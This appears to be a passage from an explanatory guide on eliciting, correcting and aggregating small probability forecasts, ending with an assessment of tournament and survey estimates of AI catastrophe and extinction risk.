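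Allowing decimals fixes this with no downside, but it doesn't make respondents use them. To express 1 in 30 million as a percentage, a respondent would have to type 0.0000033.

### "1 in X"

Writing a small probability as "1 in X" avoids zeros after the decimal point. But it also encourages very small answers, possibly because people mostly see this format used for lotteries and freak accidents, whereas they know percentages from election forecasts. Respondents can also add an extra zero to X without noticing, which makes the probability ten times smaller.

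Analysts should also convert "1 in X" answers to probabilities before averaging them, because averaging the Xs gives the wrong result. If one person says 1 in 10 and another says 1 in 1,000, their average probability is 5.05 percent, but averaging the Xs gives 1 in 505, or about 0.2 percent.

### Scales that give small numbers more room

On a line running from 0 to 100 percent, values below 1 percent take up only a hundredth of the length. In 2000, Steven Woloshin and co-authors proposed a scale for questions about health risks that enlarges the stretch between 0 and 1 percent under a drawing of a magnifying glass, so that people have space to mark values there. The drawing could also suggest that the answer is below 1 percent, so a study of such a scale needs events with known frequencies above and below 1 percent.

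A fully logarithmic scale gives each factor of ten the same length. If the line runs from 1 in 10 million up to certainty, the distance between 1 and 5 percent takes up a tenth of it, compared with a twenty-fifth of an ordinary line. The drawback is that the line can never reach zero, so someone has to decide where it ends. That choice can affect the answers, because people who are unsure often mark near the middle. The middle of this line is about 1 in 3,000, but if the line stopped at 1 in 1,000, the middle would be about 3 percent. On an ordinary line it is 50 percent. A researcher can measure the effect by giving different people lines that end at different probabilities.

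### Comparison with known risks

An interviewer can ask whether an event is more or less likely than being struck by lightning, rather than asking for a number, and repeat the question with other risks until the event's probability is placed between those of two risks. Forecasting Research Institute and Morris (2023), in *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*, mention this as a method the institute might try and note that perception researchers often use such comparisons.

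The choice of comparisons matters at least as much as the method. Lightning is a risk to one person over a lifetime, so it is an awkward comparison for an event that may happen to a whole country by next December. It is also far too rare to help anyone choose between 1 and 5 percent. Coin flips suit that range better. The chance of getting all heads is 6.3 percent for four flips, 3.1 percent for five, 1.6 percent for six and 0.8 percent for seven. Coin flips also don't frighten respondents or require them to know accident statistics.

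An interviewer can test whether the first comparison pulls answers towards it by starting some people with four heads and others with seven. If the two groups' answers end up far apart, those answers mostly reflect the starting comparison.

### Order of magnitude first

Stan Pinsent, commenting on the plan by the Forecasting Research Institute and Morris, suggests first asking people which range the probability falls in, such as 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 or 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000, and then having them narrow it down. This makes them consider very small numbers without relying on what they know about lightning. The proposal is sensible, but Pinsent doesn't test it, and the ranges could influence people just as the institute's examples did.

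The first step doesn't help forecasters tell 1 percent from 5 percent, because both lie in the band from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10. They can only distinguish the two when narrowing down within that band. One percent is also the edge of a band, so a forecaster who hesitates between 0.9 and 1.1 percent has to choose between what look like different orders of magnitude.

### Fixing the probability and asking for the quantity

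Some unlikely events are extreme values of a measurable quantity, such as the number of deaths in an epidemic. For these events, the interviewer can name a probability and ask for the matching number of deaths, instead of asking how likely more than a million deaths are. Karger and colleagues recommend a tool that works this way. Forecasters using it give, for example, a number of deaths so low that they think the actual total has less than a 1 percent or 0.1 percent chance of being that low.

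*The Psychometric Properties of Probability and Quantile Forecasts* compares quantile questions, which fix the probability and ask for the matching value, with ordinary probability questions, using simulations and data from 1,147 people who took five surveys. Quantile questions seem to measure forecasting skill more reliably, which helps in picking good forecasters. But they can measure overall skill reliably even if people's answers at the 1 percent point are poor. They also don't work for events with no underlying quantity, such as a president's resignation.

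### Splitting an event into parts

Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler's support theory, published in 1994, explains why a list of causes makes an event seem more likely. In the theory, people judge descriptions of events, and each description calls up a certain amount of support, meaning how strong the evidence for it seems. If A and B are the two possibilities, the judged probability of A is

support for A / (support for A + support for B)

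People usually find more support for A when they see its parts listed than when they see A named alone, because the list reminds them of possibilities they had overlooked and makes each one more vivid.

Suppose a forecaster gives "a large bank fails this year" support of 2 and "no large bank fails" support of 98. The judged probability of a failure is 2 percent. If the first description is changed to "a large bank fails this year because of bad loans, a run by depositors, fraud, a cyberattack or something else", and each of the five parts gets support of 1, the total is 5. The judged probability rises to 5/103, or 4.9 percent, even though the forecaster has learned nothing new about banks.

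The higher figure isn't necessarily wrong, since the shorter question may have led people to forget about fraud. But using whole percentages inflates the total further. A forecaster who considers ten possible causes and gives each at least 1 percent will reach at least 10 percent in total, however unlikely the event is. Noise also pushes estimates near zero upward, and these errors add up across the causes.

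The parts can be periods or places as well as causes. Karger and colleagues give the example of someone who assigns a lower probability to a war anywhere than their own probabilities for the separate regions imply. They propose that forecasters practise spotting such contradictions, especially for events with probabilities close to zero.

Splitting an event into successive steps can have the opposite effect. If an event requires five steps, and each has a 50 percent chance once the previous one has happened, the probability of all five is 3.1 percent. A forecaster who says 40 percent for each step gets 1.0 percent, and one who says 60 percent gets 7.8 percent. Karger and colleagues stress that splitting lets forecasters work with ordinary probabilities for longer before the product becomes tiny. But modest errors repeated at every step can produce estimates anywhere from 1 percent to more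 than 5 percent.

Questions can also be split by severity. The tournament counted humanity as extinct if fewer than 5,000 people survived, which means the death of 99.99994 percent of the population. Vasco Grilo, another commenter on the plan by Forecasting Research Institute and Morris, suspects that many forecasters were imagining losses of 99 to 99.99 percent, and suggests asking about several intermediate levels. Grilo expects this to lower the extinction estimates. It may, and the answers would at least show whether forecasters had distinguished a terrible catastrophe from extinction.

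### The institute's plan to test very small probabilities

The institute's September 2023 plan was to measure how well top forecasters compare very small probabilities. Researchers would check whether forecasters with good incentives make consistent judgments about very unlikely events, and whether their judgments are accurate in simulated worlds, where the researchers can work out the right answer.

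The plan responds to the argument that if forecasters can't tell 0.001 percent from 0.000001 percent, we should take the precaution of treating a catastrophe with the lower forecast as if it had the higher one. Pinsent objects that mistakes probably run mostly in one direction. People rarely think about chances as small as 0.000001 percent, so someone who believes a chance is that small may well say 0.001 percent. The reverse mistake should be less common. If Pinsent is right, raising the low forecasts would correct an error that few people make.

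The consistency test can expose forecasters who have no stable view, but it can't show that a stable view is correct. A forecaster who doubles every small probability can pass, because the doubled parts still add up to the doubled whole. Testing forecasters in simulated worlds would catch this error. A computer can also run the 300,000 or so independent trials needed to distinguish those two very small probabilities by outcomes. But a simulation can't test whether people know which rules the real world follows. Karger and colleagues, who had proposed simulated worlds for training a year earlier, warn that skills learned in one subject have proved very hard to carry over to another.

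Another approach, which Karger described in the interview by Rodriguez and Harris, is to ask about events with known frequencies, such as deaths from lightning or falling fridges, and compare the accuracy of different formats. Pavel Atanasov was leading a large experiment on formats for low and middling probabilities. By September 2024 it had collected forecasts from a few hundred people, and some formats were producing more accurate small probabilities than others, but Karger did not know whether the result would hold up. He did not say which formats did better, so the result is encouraging but can't yet guide the choice of format.

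In related work published since, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scores the participants on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. Even if all 38 had been about unlikely events and none had happened, the true rate could still have been nearly 8 percent. *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, a companion article, explains that simple rules did well partly because many of the unlikely events didn't happen. It also reports no correlation between people's accuracy on these questions and their beliefs about existential risk, so we can't use the scores to decide whose very small probabilities to believe. The scoring also doesn't compare different ways of asking for a probability.

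### Writing the question and checking the answers

No question format has proved reliable enough to use alone, so it is safest to ask in more than one way and look at where the answers differ.

1. State the event, the deadline and the rule for deciding whether it happened. If severity matters, give the threshold as a number of people or dollars.
2. Let forecasters enter as many decimals as they like, and show the same answer in the other format as they type, so that someone who enters 0.5 percent also sees "1 in 200".
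3. If you offer comparisons, include some that are clearly more likely than the event and some that are clearly less likely. Give a different list to part of the group, and none to another part.
4. Ask about the whole event before asking about its parts. Make sure the parts don't overlap, and include "any other cause".
5. Later, preferably on another day, ask for the probability that the event will not happen, and for the probability of a more severe version. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) tests AI models with questions of this kind. It takes events from ForecastBench and adds their complements, versions with shifted thresholds, and rewordings. A model may get the related questions in the same chat, with its earlier answer still in view. People who can see their earlier answers can make the numbers match without thinking again, which is a reason to separate the questions.
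6. Show forecasters what their answers imply and let them revise. Pinsent gives the example of someone who puts the existential risk from all biological causes at 1 percent and from natural pandemics at 0.8 percent. That person should hear that they've attributed 80 percent of the biological risk to nature.
7. Keep the original answers along with the revised ones. If the formats still disagree by enough to change the decision, report the range.

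Suppose a forecaster gives a 2 percent chance that a large bank will fail this year. A week later the same person gives a 95 percent chance that none will, and a 1 percent chance to each of five separate causes of a first failure. The last two answers both imply a 5 percent chance of failure. Both may be too high, because listing the causes may have inflated one and the forecaster may have been reluctant to go above 95 percent in the other. But a client who heard only the first answer would have turned down a safeguard that is worth buying if the chance is 5 percent, without knowing that the forecaster was undecided between 2 and 5 percent.

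## Setting and combining small probabilities

However carefully someone words the question, the forecaster still has to work out an answer. The usual starting point is the base rate. Suppose that about 1 in 100 banks of a certain kind fails each year. A forecaster considering one of them can start at 1 percent for the year, and then needs to check how long the question stays open. If the rate is steady and p is the chance for one year, the chance over t years is

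1 − (1 − p)ᵗ

A 1 percent chance per year is equivalent to 0.08 percent for a month and 4.9 percent for five years. Two people who say 1 percent and 5 percent may therefore agree, if the first means one year and the second means five. Multiplying the annual chance by the number of years is accurate enough for short periods, but over a century it gives 100 percent, when the correct figure is 63 percent.

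The forecast should also fall as time passes. If a five-year question starts at 4.9 percent and the bank survives the first four years, the remaining chance is 1 percent. If the forecaster never updates the original number, it will be too high by a factor of five.

Real rates often change over time. For example, a government is more likely to fall in a month with an election. Uncertainty about the rate also matters over long periods. Suppose a forecaster thinks the yearly chance of an event is equally likely to be zero or 2 percent. The chance that the event happens is then 1 percent over one year and 4.8 percent over five, almost the same as with a known rate of 1 percent. Over 50 years it is 32 percent, compared with 39 percent for the known rate.

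The forecaster then adjusts the base rate using evidence about the particular case. Suppose 40 percent of the banks that failed had changed auditors the year before, compared with 8 percent of those that survived, and this bank has just changed auditors. The change is five times as common among failures, so it multiplies the odds of failure by five, from 1:99 to 5:99, which is a probability of 4.8 percent. To move from 1 to 5 percent, a forecaster needs evidence that is about five times as likely if the event is coming as if it isn't. A worrying newspaper article may not be strong enough, since newspapers also print worrying articles about banks that survive.

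### Multiplying the steps

Some events have no useful base rate but can only happen through a series of steps. A forecaster can estimate the probability of such an event by multiplying the probabilities of the steps, as long as each one is the probability given that the earlier steps have happened.

Suppose a hospital loses all power only if the mains fail and the backup generator doesn't start. The mains have a 10 percent chance of failing this year, and the generator fails 10 percent of its routine tests. Multiplying these gives 1 percent, which is right only if the two failures are independent. But the engineers run the tests on ordinary days, while the mains mostly fail in floods, which can also reach the generator in the basement. If the generator fails in half of the power cuts, the chance of losing all power is 5 percent.

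The forecaster's own uncertainty can also link the steps. Suppose someone thinks each of three steps has a chance of either 10 or 50 percent, finds both equally plausible, and so uses 30 percent for each, which gives a product of 2.7 percent. But all three chances may depend on the same unknown fact, such as whether a regulator is competent. They are then all 10 percent if the regulator is competent and all 50 percent if not, so the product is either 0.1 or 12.5 percent, and the average is 6.3 percent.

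Dependence can also lower the combined probability, for instance if the first failure puts everyone on alert. The product covers only one way for the event to happen. The hospital could also lose power because of a fire in its main switchboard, and the forecaster has to add the chance of that.

### Allowing for a flawed argument

Multiplying steps, or any other calculation, can produce a very small number with a mistake in it. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a calculated risk is only the risk if the argument behind it is sound. Write X for the event and A for "the argument is sound". Then

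P(X) = P(X|A) P(A) + P(X|not A) P(not A)

where P(X|A) is the probability of X if A is true. Suppose a safety report calculates a risk of one in a million. A reader thinks there is a 1 percent chance that the argument is flawed, and a 5 percent risk if it is. The calculation contributes about one in a million to the total and the possible flaw contributes 1 percent of 5 percent, or 500 in a million. The risk is now about 1 in 2,000, and nearly all of it comes from the possible flaw.

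One percent is not too high an estimate for the chance of a serious flaw. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1 and 1 percent of papers if all papers were scrutinized as closely as those in the top journals, and many flawed papers are never retracted. They also cite a check of papers in *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* that found errors in about 11 percent of the statistical results, though most were slips in rounding or copying. Mistakes also happen when the stakes are high. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons, but the actual yield was 15 because their model left out a reaction involving one form of lithium.

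The risk if the argument is flawed is much harder to estimate, and the result depends on it just as much. If the reader in the example had chosen 0.1 percent instead of 5 percent, the total would have been 1 in 91,000 instead of 1 in 2,000. Ord and colleagues concede that few people would claim to know this number for a disaster at a particle collider. A reasonable choice is the probability the forecaster would have given without the argument, since a flawed argument leaves only the other evidence. This will often be the base rate, and seldom 50 percent.

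One of their own cases shows that a flaw in a safety argument doesn't necessarily mean the danger is greater. The safety report for a collider at Brookhaven in the United States put the risk of creating a destructive form of matter below 2 in a billion per year, using an argument of about 30 steps. Even a 1 in 10,000 chance of error at each step would give about a 0.3 percent chance of an error somewhere in the argument. After the collider had run for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a flaw. The report had relied on the Earth's survival so far as evidence of safety, but if the Earth had been destroyed, nobody would be around to observe it. Their corrected argument put the risk below one in a trillion per year.

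Ord and colleagues argue that extra uncertainty is more likely to raise than lower a calculated risk that is close to zero, because almost any other value is higher. This reasoning works for one in a million but not for 5 percent. If a forecaster calculates 5 percent but thinks there is a 25 percent chance that the argument is worthless and the base rate of 1 percent applies instead, allowing for that chance lowers the forecast to 4 percent.

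The allowance also matters less when the calculated number is larger. If the calculated risk is 1 percent, and the argument has a 10 percent chance of a flaw that would make the risk 5 percent, the total is 1.4 percent. Reaching 5 percent would take a much weaker argument, such as one with a 20 percent chance of a flaw that would make the risk 21 percent. Forecasters should make the allowance only once, because someone who says 1 percent after thinking about everything that could be wrong has already included it.

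A second argument helps if it doesn't share the weaknesses of the first. If two independent arguments each have a 1 percent chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is 1 in 10,000. If the risk is 5 percent when both are flawed, the one-in-a-million estimate rises to about 6 in a million. With only one argument, it would rise to about 1 in 2,000. Physicists did something similar when they assessed whether the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva could make dangerous black holes. They argued that any such black hole would evaporate at once. They added that a black hole stable enough to survive would probably be unable to lose its electric charge, and that if it could, cosmic rays would already have made similar black holes that destroyed dense stars astronomers can still see. These arguments all rely on physics, so they aren't fully independent, but they would all fail only if several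 different things were wrong.

### Going below 1 percent

The allowance makes some tiny numbers meaningless. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), one of those physicists mentioned a chance of disaster below 10⁻⁴⁰ at a conference, and the chance that such a number is wrong is far greater than the number. Even if the chance of a flaw were only 1 in 10,000, and the risk of disaster given a flaw were 1 in 10 billion, the total risk would be at least 10⁻¹⁴, which is 10²⁶ times larger than 10⁻⁴⁰.

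Yet many probabilities far below 1 percent are justified. A ticket in a lottery that draws 6 numbers from 49 has about a 1 in 14 million chance of winning. Allowing a 1 percent chance that the draw is rigged barely changes this, because whoever rigged it probably favored a different ticket. The main thing to check before going below 1 percent is whether the event would still be very unlikely if the argument for the low number were flawed.

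Ord and colleagues give an expert estimate of about one in a billion per year for a large asteroid impact. They recommend testing such estimates against smaller, more common disasters. Scientists can do this for asteroids because small ones hit the Earth often enough. A calculation that predicts the right number of small impacts is less likely to be badly wrong about large ones.

Small probabilities are also unavoidable when there are many possible outcomes. If 50 people might become a party's next leader and five of them have a combined 95 percent chance, the other 45 share 5 percent, or about 0.1 percent each on average. A forecaster who gives everyone at least 1 percent gives those 45 people at least 45 percent in total.

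A forecaster who has no known mechanism, long record or competing outcomes to work from can imagine answering 1,000 questions in the same way and estimate how many answers would be wrong. If misreading a question or missing a piece of news would cause an error in five of them, or 0.5 percent, a forecast of 0.1 percent is too low.

A probability of zero differs from a very small one because no evidence can change it. Evidence multiplies the odds, and zero times anything is zero. A proof that an event is impossible shows only that P(X|A) is zero, so the total probability can still be above zero. Like Friedman and colleagues, Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues (2022), in *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators*, avoided infinite values by changing every 0 and 100 percent in the Good Judgment Project's data to 1 and 99 percent. This fix is practical, but it hides the difference between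 people who felt certain and people who meant 1 percent.

### Combining several forecasters

Suppose five forecasters have each gone through these steps for the same event. Four say 1 percent and one says 21 percent. The mean of their forecasts is 5 percent, and the median is 1 percent. Another common rule, the geometric mean of odds, multiplies the five odds together and takes the fifth root, which gives 1.9 percent. The client's choice of rule can therefore decide whether the answer is 1 or 5 percent.

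| Five forecasts | Mean | Geometric mean of odds | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four at 1%, one at 21% | 5.0% | 1.9% | 1.0% |
| Four at 5%, one at 1 in a million | 4.0% | 0.6% | 5.0% |

When probabilities are small, one high forecast can dominate the mean, and one extremely low forecast can dominate the geometric mean of odds. A single forecast of zero makes the geometric mean zero. Using the median limits the influence of both kinds of outlier, even when the outlying forecaster has useful information.

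The right rule depends on why the forecasters disagree. Each may rely on a different theory, with one of the theories right and no way to tell which. In that case the mean is correct. If they all have the same evidence but misjudge it at random, the mean will be too high, for the reason given earlier, and the geometric mean of odds does better. In the earlier example, where half the forecasters said 0.2 percent and half said 4.8 percent, it gives the true 1 percent. If the forecaster who said 21 percent has seen the bank's accounts and the others haven't, 21 percent may be better than any average.

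So it is worth asking an outlying forecaster for reasons before choosing a formula. Evidence from AI forecasters supports this. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) ran a language model ten times on each ForecastBench question. The mean and median of the ten forecasts had nearly the same Brier score, 0.1140 and 0.1138. When another model read all ten forecasts and gave its own, the score worsened to 0.1168 because the model gave outliers too much weight. When it instead identified the disagreements, searched for facts that could settle them, and changed the mean only if it was confident, the score improved to 0.1125.

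No single formula for combining forecasts does best in every comparison. *Principled extremizing of aggregated forecasts* (Sevilla, 2021) tested several on 899 resolved Metaculus questions, giving recent forecasts more weight. The geometric mean of odds had the best log score, at −0.370, compared with −0.381 for the median and −0.392 for the mean. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (Peng, Luo and colleagues, 2026) combined forecasts from pairs of language models on ForecastBench. The mean did at least as well as the better model in 66 percent of 1,121 pairs, and the geometric mean of odds did so in 61 percent. Using weights learned from past questions raised the share to 96 percent. Those weights don't have to add up to 1, so they can scale all the forecasts up or down as well as favour the better model.

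Satopää and colleagues studied why averaging helps, using forecasts made 30 days before Good Judgment Project questions resolved. For forecasters without training, taking the mean reduced noise, which improved the Brier score by about 0.07, but it also pulled forecasts towards 50 percent and lost information, which worsened the score by about 0.02. Most of that harm disappeared when they converted the probabilities to a scale without end points, based on the normal distribution, averaged them there and converted back. For the five forecasters above, this method gives 2.2 percent, close to the geometric mean of odds.

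These results all come from questions of every kind, so they don't show which rule is best below 5 percent. When the rules disagree enough to change a decision, the client should see all the individual forecasts.

### Extremizing

Averages of forecasts are often too close to 50 percent, and a common remedy is to push them towards 0 or 100 percent by a formula. In its simplest form, extremizing raises the odds to a power a:

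new odds = (old odds)ᵃ

Raising the odds to the power of 1.5 turns a probability of 5 percent (odds of 1 to 19) into 1.2 percent (about 1 to 83), and 1 percent into 0.1 percent.

*Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* (Baron, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) gives two justifications. The first is the noise effect described earlier, which distorts the mean but not the median or, arguably, the average of log odds. The second is that forecasters who feel they are missing information are cautious. This makes all three averages too cautious, because the group as a whole has more information than any member.

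Missing information can have a large effect. Suppose an event has a base rate of 10 percent, and five forecasters each have a different, independent piece of evidence that halves the odds. Each forecasts 5.3 percent, so any average of their forecasts is also 5.3 percent. Someone who had all five pieces would halve the odds five times and forecast 0.35 percent.

Extremizing usually improves overall scores. In Sevilla's test, an exponent of 1.55 raised the log score of the geometric mean of odds from −0.370 to −0.350, though Sevilla chose that exponent after seeing the outcomes. Eric Neyman and Tim Roughgarden derived a value of about 1.73 from theory, without using these outcomes, and it did almost as well, at −0.351. When Alur and colleagues applied the same value to the mean of their ten AI forecasts, the Brier score improved from 0.1140 to 0.1076. For the superforecasters on the same questions,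 the best exponent was 1.72.

These results are weak evidence about small probabilities. Alur and colleagues found that the largest gains came from forecasts between 20 and 40 percent and between 60 and 80 percent. Near 0 and 100 percent, a correct forecast's Brier score can hardly improve. Moving the forecast from 99.5 to 99.9 percent, for example, improves the score by just 0.000024. An exponent that suits the middle of the scale can therefore be badly wrong below 5 percent with little effect on the overall score.

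The best exponent also varies a lot. *Aggregating forecasts*, a summary of a 2014 paper by Satopää and other co-authors, reports that the exponent with the best Brier score lay between 1.161 and 3.921. The choice of exponent doesn't affect a forecast of 50 percent, but a forecast of 5 percent becomes 3.2 percent at the lower value and about 0.001 percent at the higher one.

### When extremizing makes a small probability worse

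Extremizing helps only if the events are rare enough, and a client can calculate the threshold. An exponent of 1.5 changes a forecast of 5 percent to 1.2 percent. This improves the Brier score only if fewer than about 3.1 percent of such events happen, which is halfway between the two forecasts, and the log score only if fewer than about 2.7 percent do. In the Good Judgment Project, 10 percent of the outcomes that individuals forecast at 5 percent happened. Those forecasts were too low by a factor of two, and extremizing would have made them too low by a factor of eight. Averages of many forecasters may behave differently, but this needs checking before they are extremized.

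The simple formula also moves the forecast in the wrong direction when the base rate is lower than the forecast. In the earlier example of a bank with a 1 percent base rate, one forecaster knows that the bank changed auditors and another knows that large depositors are leaving. Each fact multiplies the odds by five, so both forecasters say 4.8 percent. If the two facts are independent, someone who knew both would say 20 percent. The simple formula with an exponent of 1.5 instead lowers the shared 4.8 percent forecast to 1.1 percent, almost back to the base rate.

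Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues (2017), in *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts*, therefore define extremizing as moving away from the base rate instead of away from 50 percent. It rains on about 10 percent of days in Phoenix, Arizona, so they count a 40 percent forecast of rain there as more extreme than a 30 percent one. *Skew-Adjusted Extremized-Mean* also describes moving away from a prior probability as the more precise method, and Satopää and Ungar (2015) make a similar recommendation for forecasts of quantities. In odds, the formula becomes

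new odds = base odds × (old odds / base odds)ᵃ

The table applies it to a forecast of 5 percent with an exponent of 1.5.

| Base rate | 5% becomes |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1.2% |
| 10% | 3.5% |
| 5% | 5.0% |
| 1% | 10.7% |

The choice of base rate now matters more than the choice of pooling rule. Sevilla's best result, a log score of −0.340, came from moving forecasts away from 36 percent, the share of the Metaculus questions that resolved "yes". Sevilla acknowledges that forecasters wouldn't have known that share in advance. The share also averages over all kinds of questions, and a better base rate for a bank failure is how often similar banks fail. One reader, Alex Mennen, suggested using the forecasts of well-calibrated people who know little about the subject, on the theory that experts start from such forecasts and adjust. This seems sensible for questions with no obvious base rate, but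 nobody in that discussion had tested it.

How far to move depends on how much the forecasters' information overlaps. Lichtendahl and colleagues derive weights for k experts who are equally well informed. After a transformation similar to log odds, the experts together get a weight of

k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

where ρ is the correlation between what they know. The base rate gets whatever weight brings the total to 1, which is negative if the experts' weight is above 1. This is the same expression that gave the effective number of correlated questions. Five experts with entirely separate information get a weight of 5, while five with a correlation of 0.5 get 1.7. If they all know exactly the same things, the weight is 1, and their average needs no extremizing from this source.

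In some cases, the combined forecast should even be closer to the base rate than the average forecast is. Lichtendahl and colleagues show that this can happen when experts share information, because together they then have less evidence than if each had separate information. They tested their method on forecasts of loan defaults, with a base rate of 8.5 percent, and of defective used cars, with a base rate of 12.3 percent, and found it more accurate than existing methods. The test is more relevant here than most because these events are fairly unlikely. But the forecasts came from algorithms trained on tens of thousands of past cases, and forecasters of wars and bank failures don't have that many.

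Results from the Good Judgment Project also indicate that extremizing helps less when forecasters share information. Satopää and colleagues tested a method that extremizes more when forecasters seem to have different information. It beat ordinary averaging for people working alone, but for groups made up almost entirely of teammates it did worse than averaging on the normal-distribution scale. After people have talked, their remaining disagreements are mostly noise, and the method treated some of that noise as separate information. Han and Budescu likewise report that experts' forecasts need less extremizing than those of non-experts, and medians less than means. There is therefore little reason to extremize a forecast of 1 percent that four superforecasters agree on after a long discussion.

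### Correcting one forecaster's numbers

A client with a forecaster's past record can fit a correction to that person instead of using a standard exponent. The usual formula has two adjustable numbers:

new odds = δ × (old odds)ᵞ

Here γ (gamma) spreads the forecasts out or pulls them together, like the exponent in extremizing, and δ (delta) shifts all of them up or down. The simple extremizing formula has no such shift. The forecaster from the opening section doubles every probability, saying 2 and 10 percent for events with chances of 1 and 5 percent. A δ of 0.45 and a γ of 0.97 correct both forecasts. Without the shift, an exponent of 1.34 correctly turns 10 percent into 5 percent, but it turns 2 percent into 0.5 percent instead of 1 percent.

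Guthrie and Franck (2024), in *Boldness-Recalibration for Binary Event Predictions*, estimate δ and γ from past forecasts and outcomes. The user can then spread the forecasts out further, as long as the estimated probability that the forecasts are well calibrated stays above a chosen level. For predictions of home wins in ice hockey, lowering that level from 99 to 95 percent widened the range of forecasts from 26–78 percent to 10–91 percent. This may help someone decide which games to bet on, but it is a bad way to get small probabilities. The home team won 53 percent of the games, so the record contains very little information about events with probabilities near zero, and the new lowest forecasts depend mostly on the shape of the formula.

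A client needs a record of someone's small probabilities to correct them, and even 100 independent forecasts of 5 percent don't provide much evidence. If the forecaster is perfectly calibrated, between one and nine of those events will happen about 97 percent of the time. A correction that matched the record exactly could then change future 5 percent forecasts to anything from 1 to 9 percent, when they should stay at 5. It is safer to apply only part of the correction until the record is much longer.

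Anyone who combines corrected forecasts also has to track which corrections they have already made. Han and Budescu cite a 2014 comparison by Brandon Turner and co-authors in which correcting the individual forecasts and then averaging their log odds improved accuracy the most. If the client extremizes the result again, the exponents multiply. Applying an exponent of 1.5 to the odds twice is the same as applying 2.25 once, and turns a forecast of 5 percent into 0.13 percent.

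## Judging a single-digit estimate of AI catastrophe

Banks fail often enough to give forecasters a base rate, but there is none for AI killing a tenth of humanity, because it has never happened. The most carefully gathered estimates come from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022 with 169 superforecasters and subject experts. Participants made individual forecasts, discussed them in teams, wrote down their reasons and revised their forecasts.

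The table gives the median answers to the two main AI questions, from a summary the institute wrote with Rose Hadshar. AI catastrophe here means that AI causes the death of more than 10 percent of humanity within five years. AI extinction means that AI leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive.

| | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe, 88 superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
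| AI catastrophe, 30 AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| AI extinction, 88 superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| AI extinction, 29 AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

Individual estimates varied widely around the medians. According to *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the middle half of the AI experts' estimates for extinction by 2100 ranged from 0.25 to 12 percent. Among superforecasters, the upper quartile was 1 percent, and the lower quartile was too close to zero to read off the graph.

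Forecasts for 2100 can't be checked in time to pay the winners, so for dates after 2030 the institute used reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting what the other experts and superforecasters will say. It also gave prizes for well-argued reasons. The people who best predicted others' answers gave lower risks. The median estimate of AI extinction by 2100 was 0.088 percent among the top fifth of superforecasters and 0.24 percent among the top fifth of AI experts.

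These lower figures shouldn't replace the others. The top fifth of the AI experts was only five people. Superforecasters scored higher only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, and Hadshar notes that they are a small social group who have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts with each other. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the people most worried about AI overestimated how worried everyone else was, but this is only indirect evidence that they were wrong about AI.

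The experts were also an unusual group, so their 3 percent is a poor guide to what AI researchers in general believe. A reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* points out that 51 percent of the experts dropped out, compared with 19 percent of the superforecasters, and suggests that those who stayed were unusually open to strange ideas. Another quotes the full report as saying that about 42 percent of the experts, compared with 9 percent of the superforecasters, had attended a meetup of effective altruists, among whom worry about AI is common.

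### Other surveys asked other questions

A larger survey in 2023 reached 2,778 AI researchers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports the results of one of its questions, on the probability that AI causes "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Among the 1,321 people who answered, the median estimate was 5 percent and the mean was 16.2 percent.

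The survey question had no deadline and included disempowerment, so a person could answer 5 percent to it and 1 percent to the tournament's question without contradicting themselves. The higher survey figure therefore doesn't by itself show that researchers are more worried than the tournament's experts.

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objects that the framing of such questions inflates the answers. AI Impacts' *FAQ*, from the group behind the survey, replies that it asked about outcomes like extinction in four different ways, and that three of the medians were 5 percent and one was 10 percent. The result therefore doesn't depend on a single wording, but all four versions could still share a bias, such as the effect of using a percentage scale, which shifted the public's answers so much in the institute's own survey.

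The estimate depends even more on who answers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports a survey that asked people at a Harvard event a slightly changed version of the researchers' question. Before the event, their median answer was between 40 and 60 percent, ten times the researchers' median. The paper attributes the gap mostly to the audience having chosen to attend, differences in the question, and two more years of AI progress.

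Newer panels have tried to use more precise questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes a standing panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. Panelists give separate forecasts for a disaster from any source that kills more than 10 percent of humanity and for one "directly caused by AI". For some questions, they also answer under specific scenarios of AI progress. The word "directly" could matter a lot, because if a terrorist used a chatbot's advice to start a pandemic, some forecasters would count the deaths and others wouldn't.

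The period an estimate covers matters too. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*, an article about an expert panel that met in late 2025, reports that many risk frameworks call a 10 percent chance of catastrophe over five years "intolerable". A steady risk that adds up to 3 percent between 2022 and 2100 comes to 0.2 percent over five years. A steady 10 percent every five years would add up to about 81 percent over the same period. The article also gives the tournament's estimate for AI extinction this century as near 3 percent. That is the AI experts' median, and the article leaves out the superforecasters' median, which was an eighth of it.

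### Which corrections carry over

Most of the corrections described earlier don't work on a 3 percent estimate of AI catastrophe, though a client who has read about overprediction may want to adjust it before using it.

Outcomes won't soon show which group's estimate is better. If humanity still exists in 2030, the superforecasters will have given that result a probability of 99.9999 percent and the AI experts 99.98 percent, so the two forecasts will have been almost equally good.

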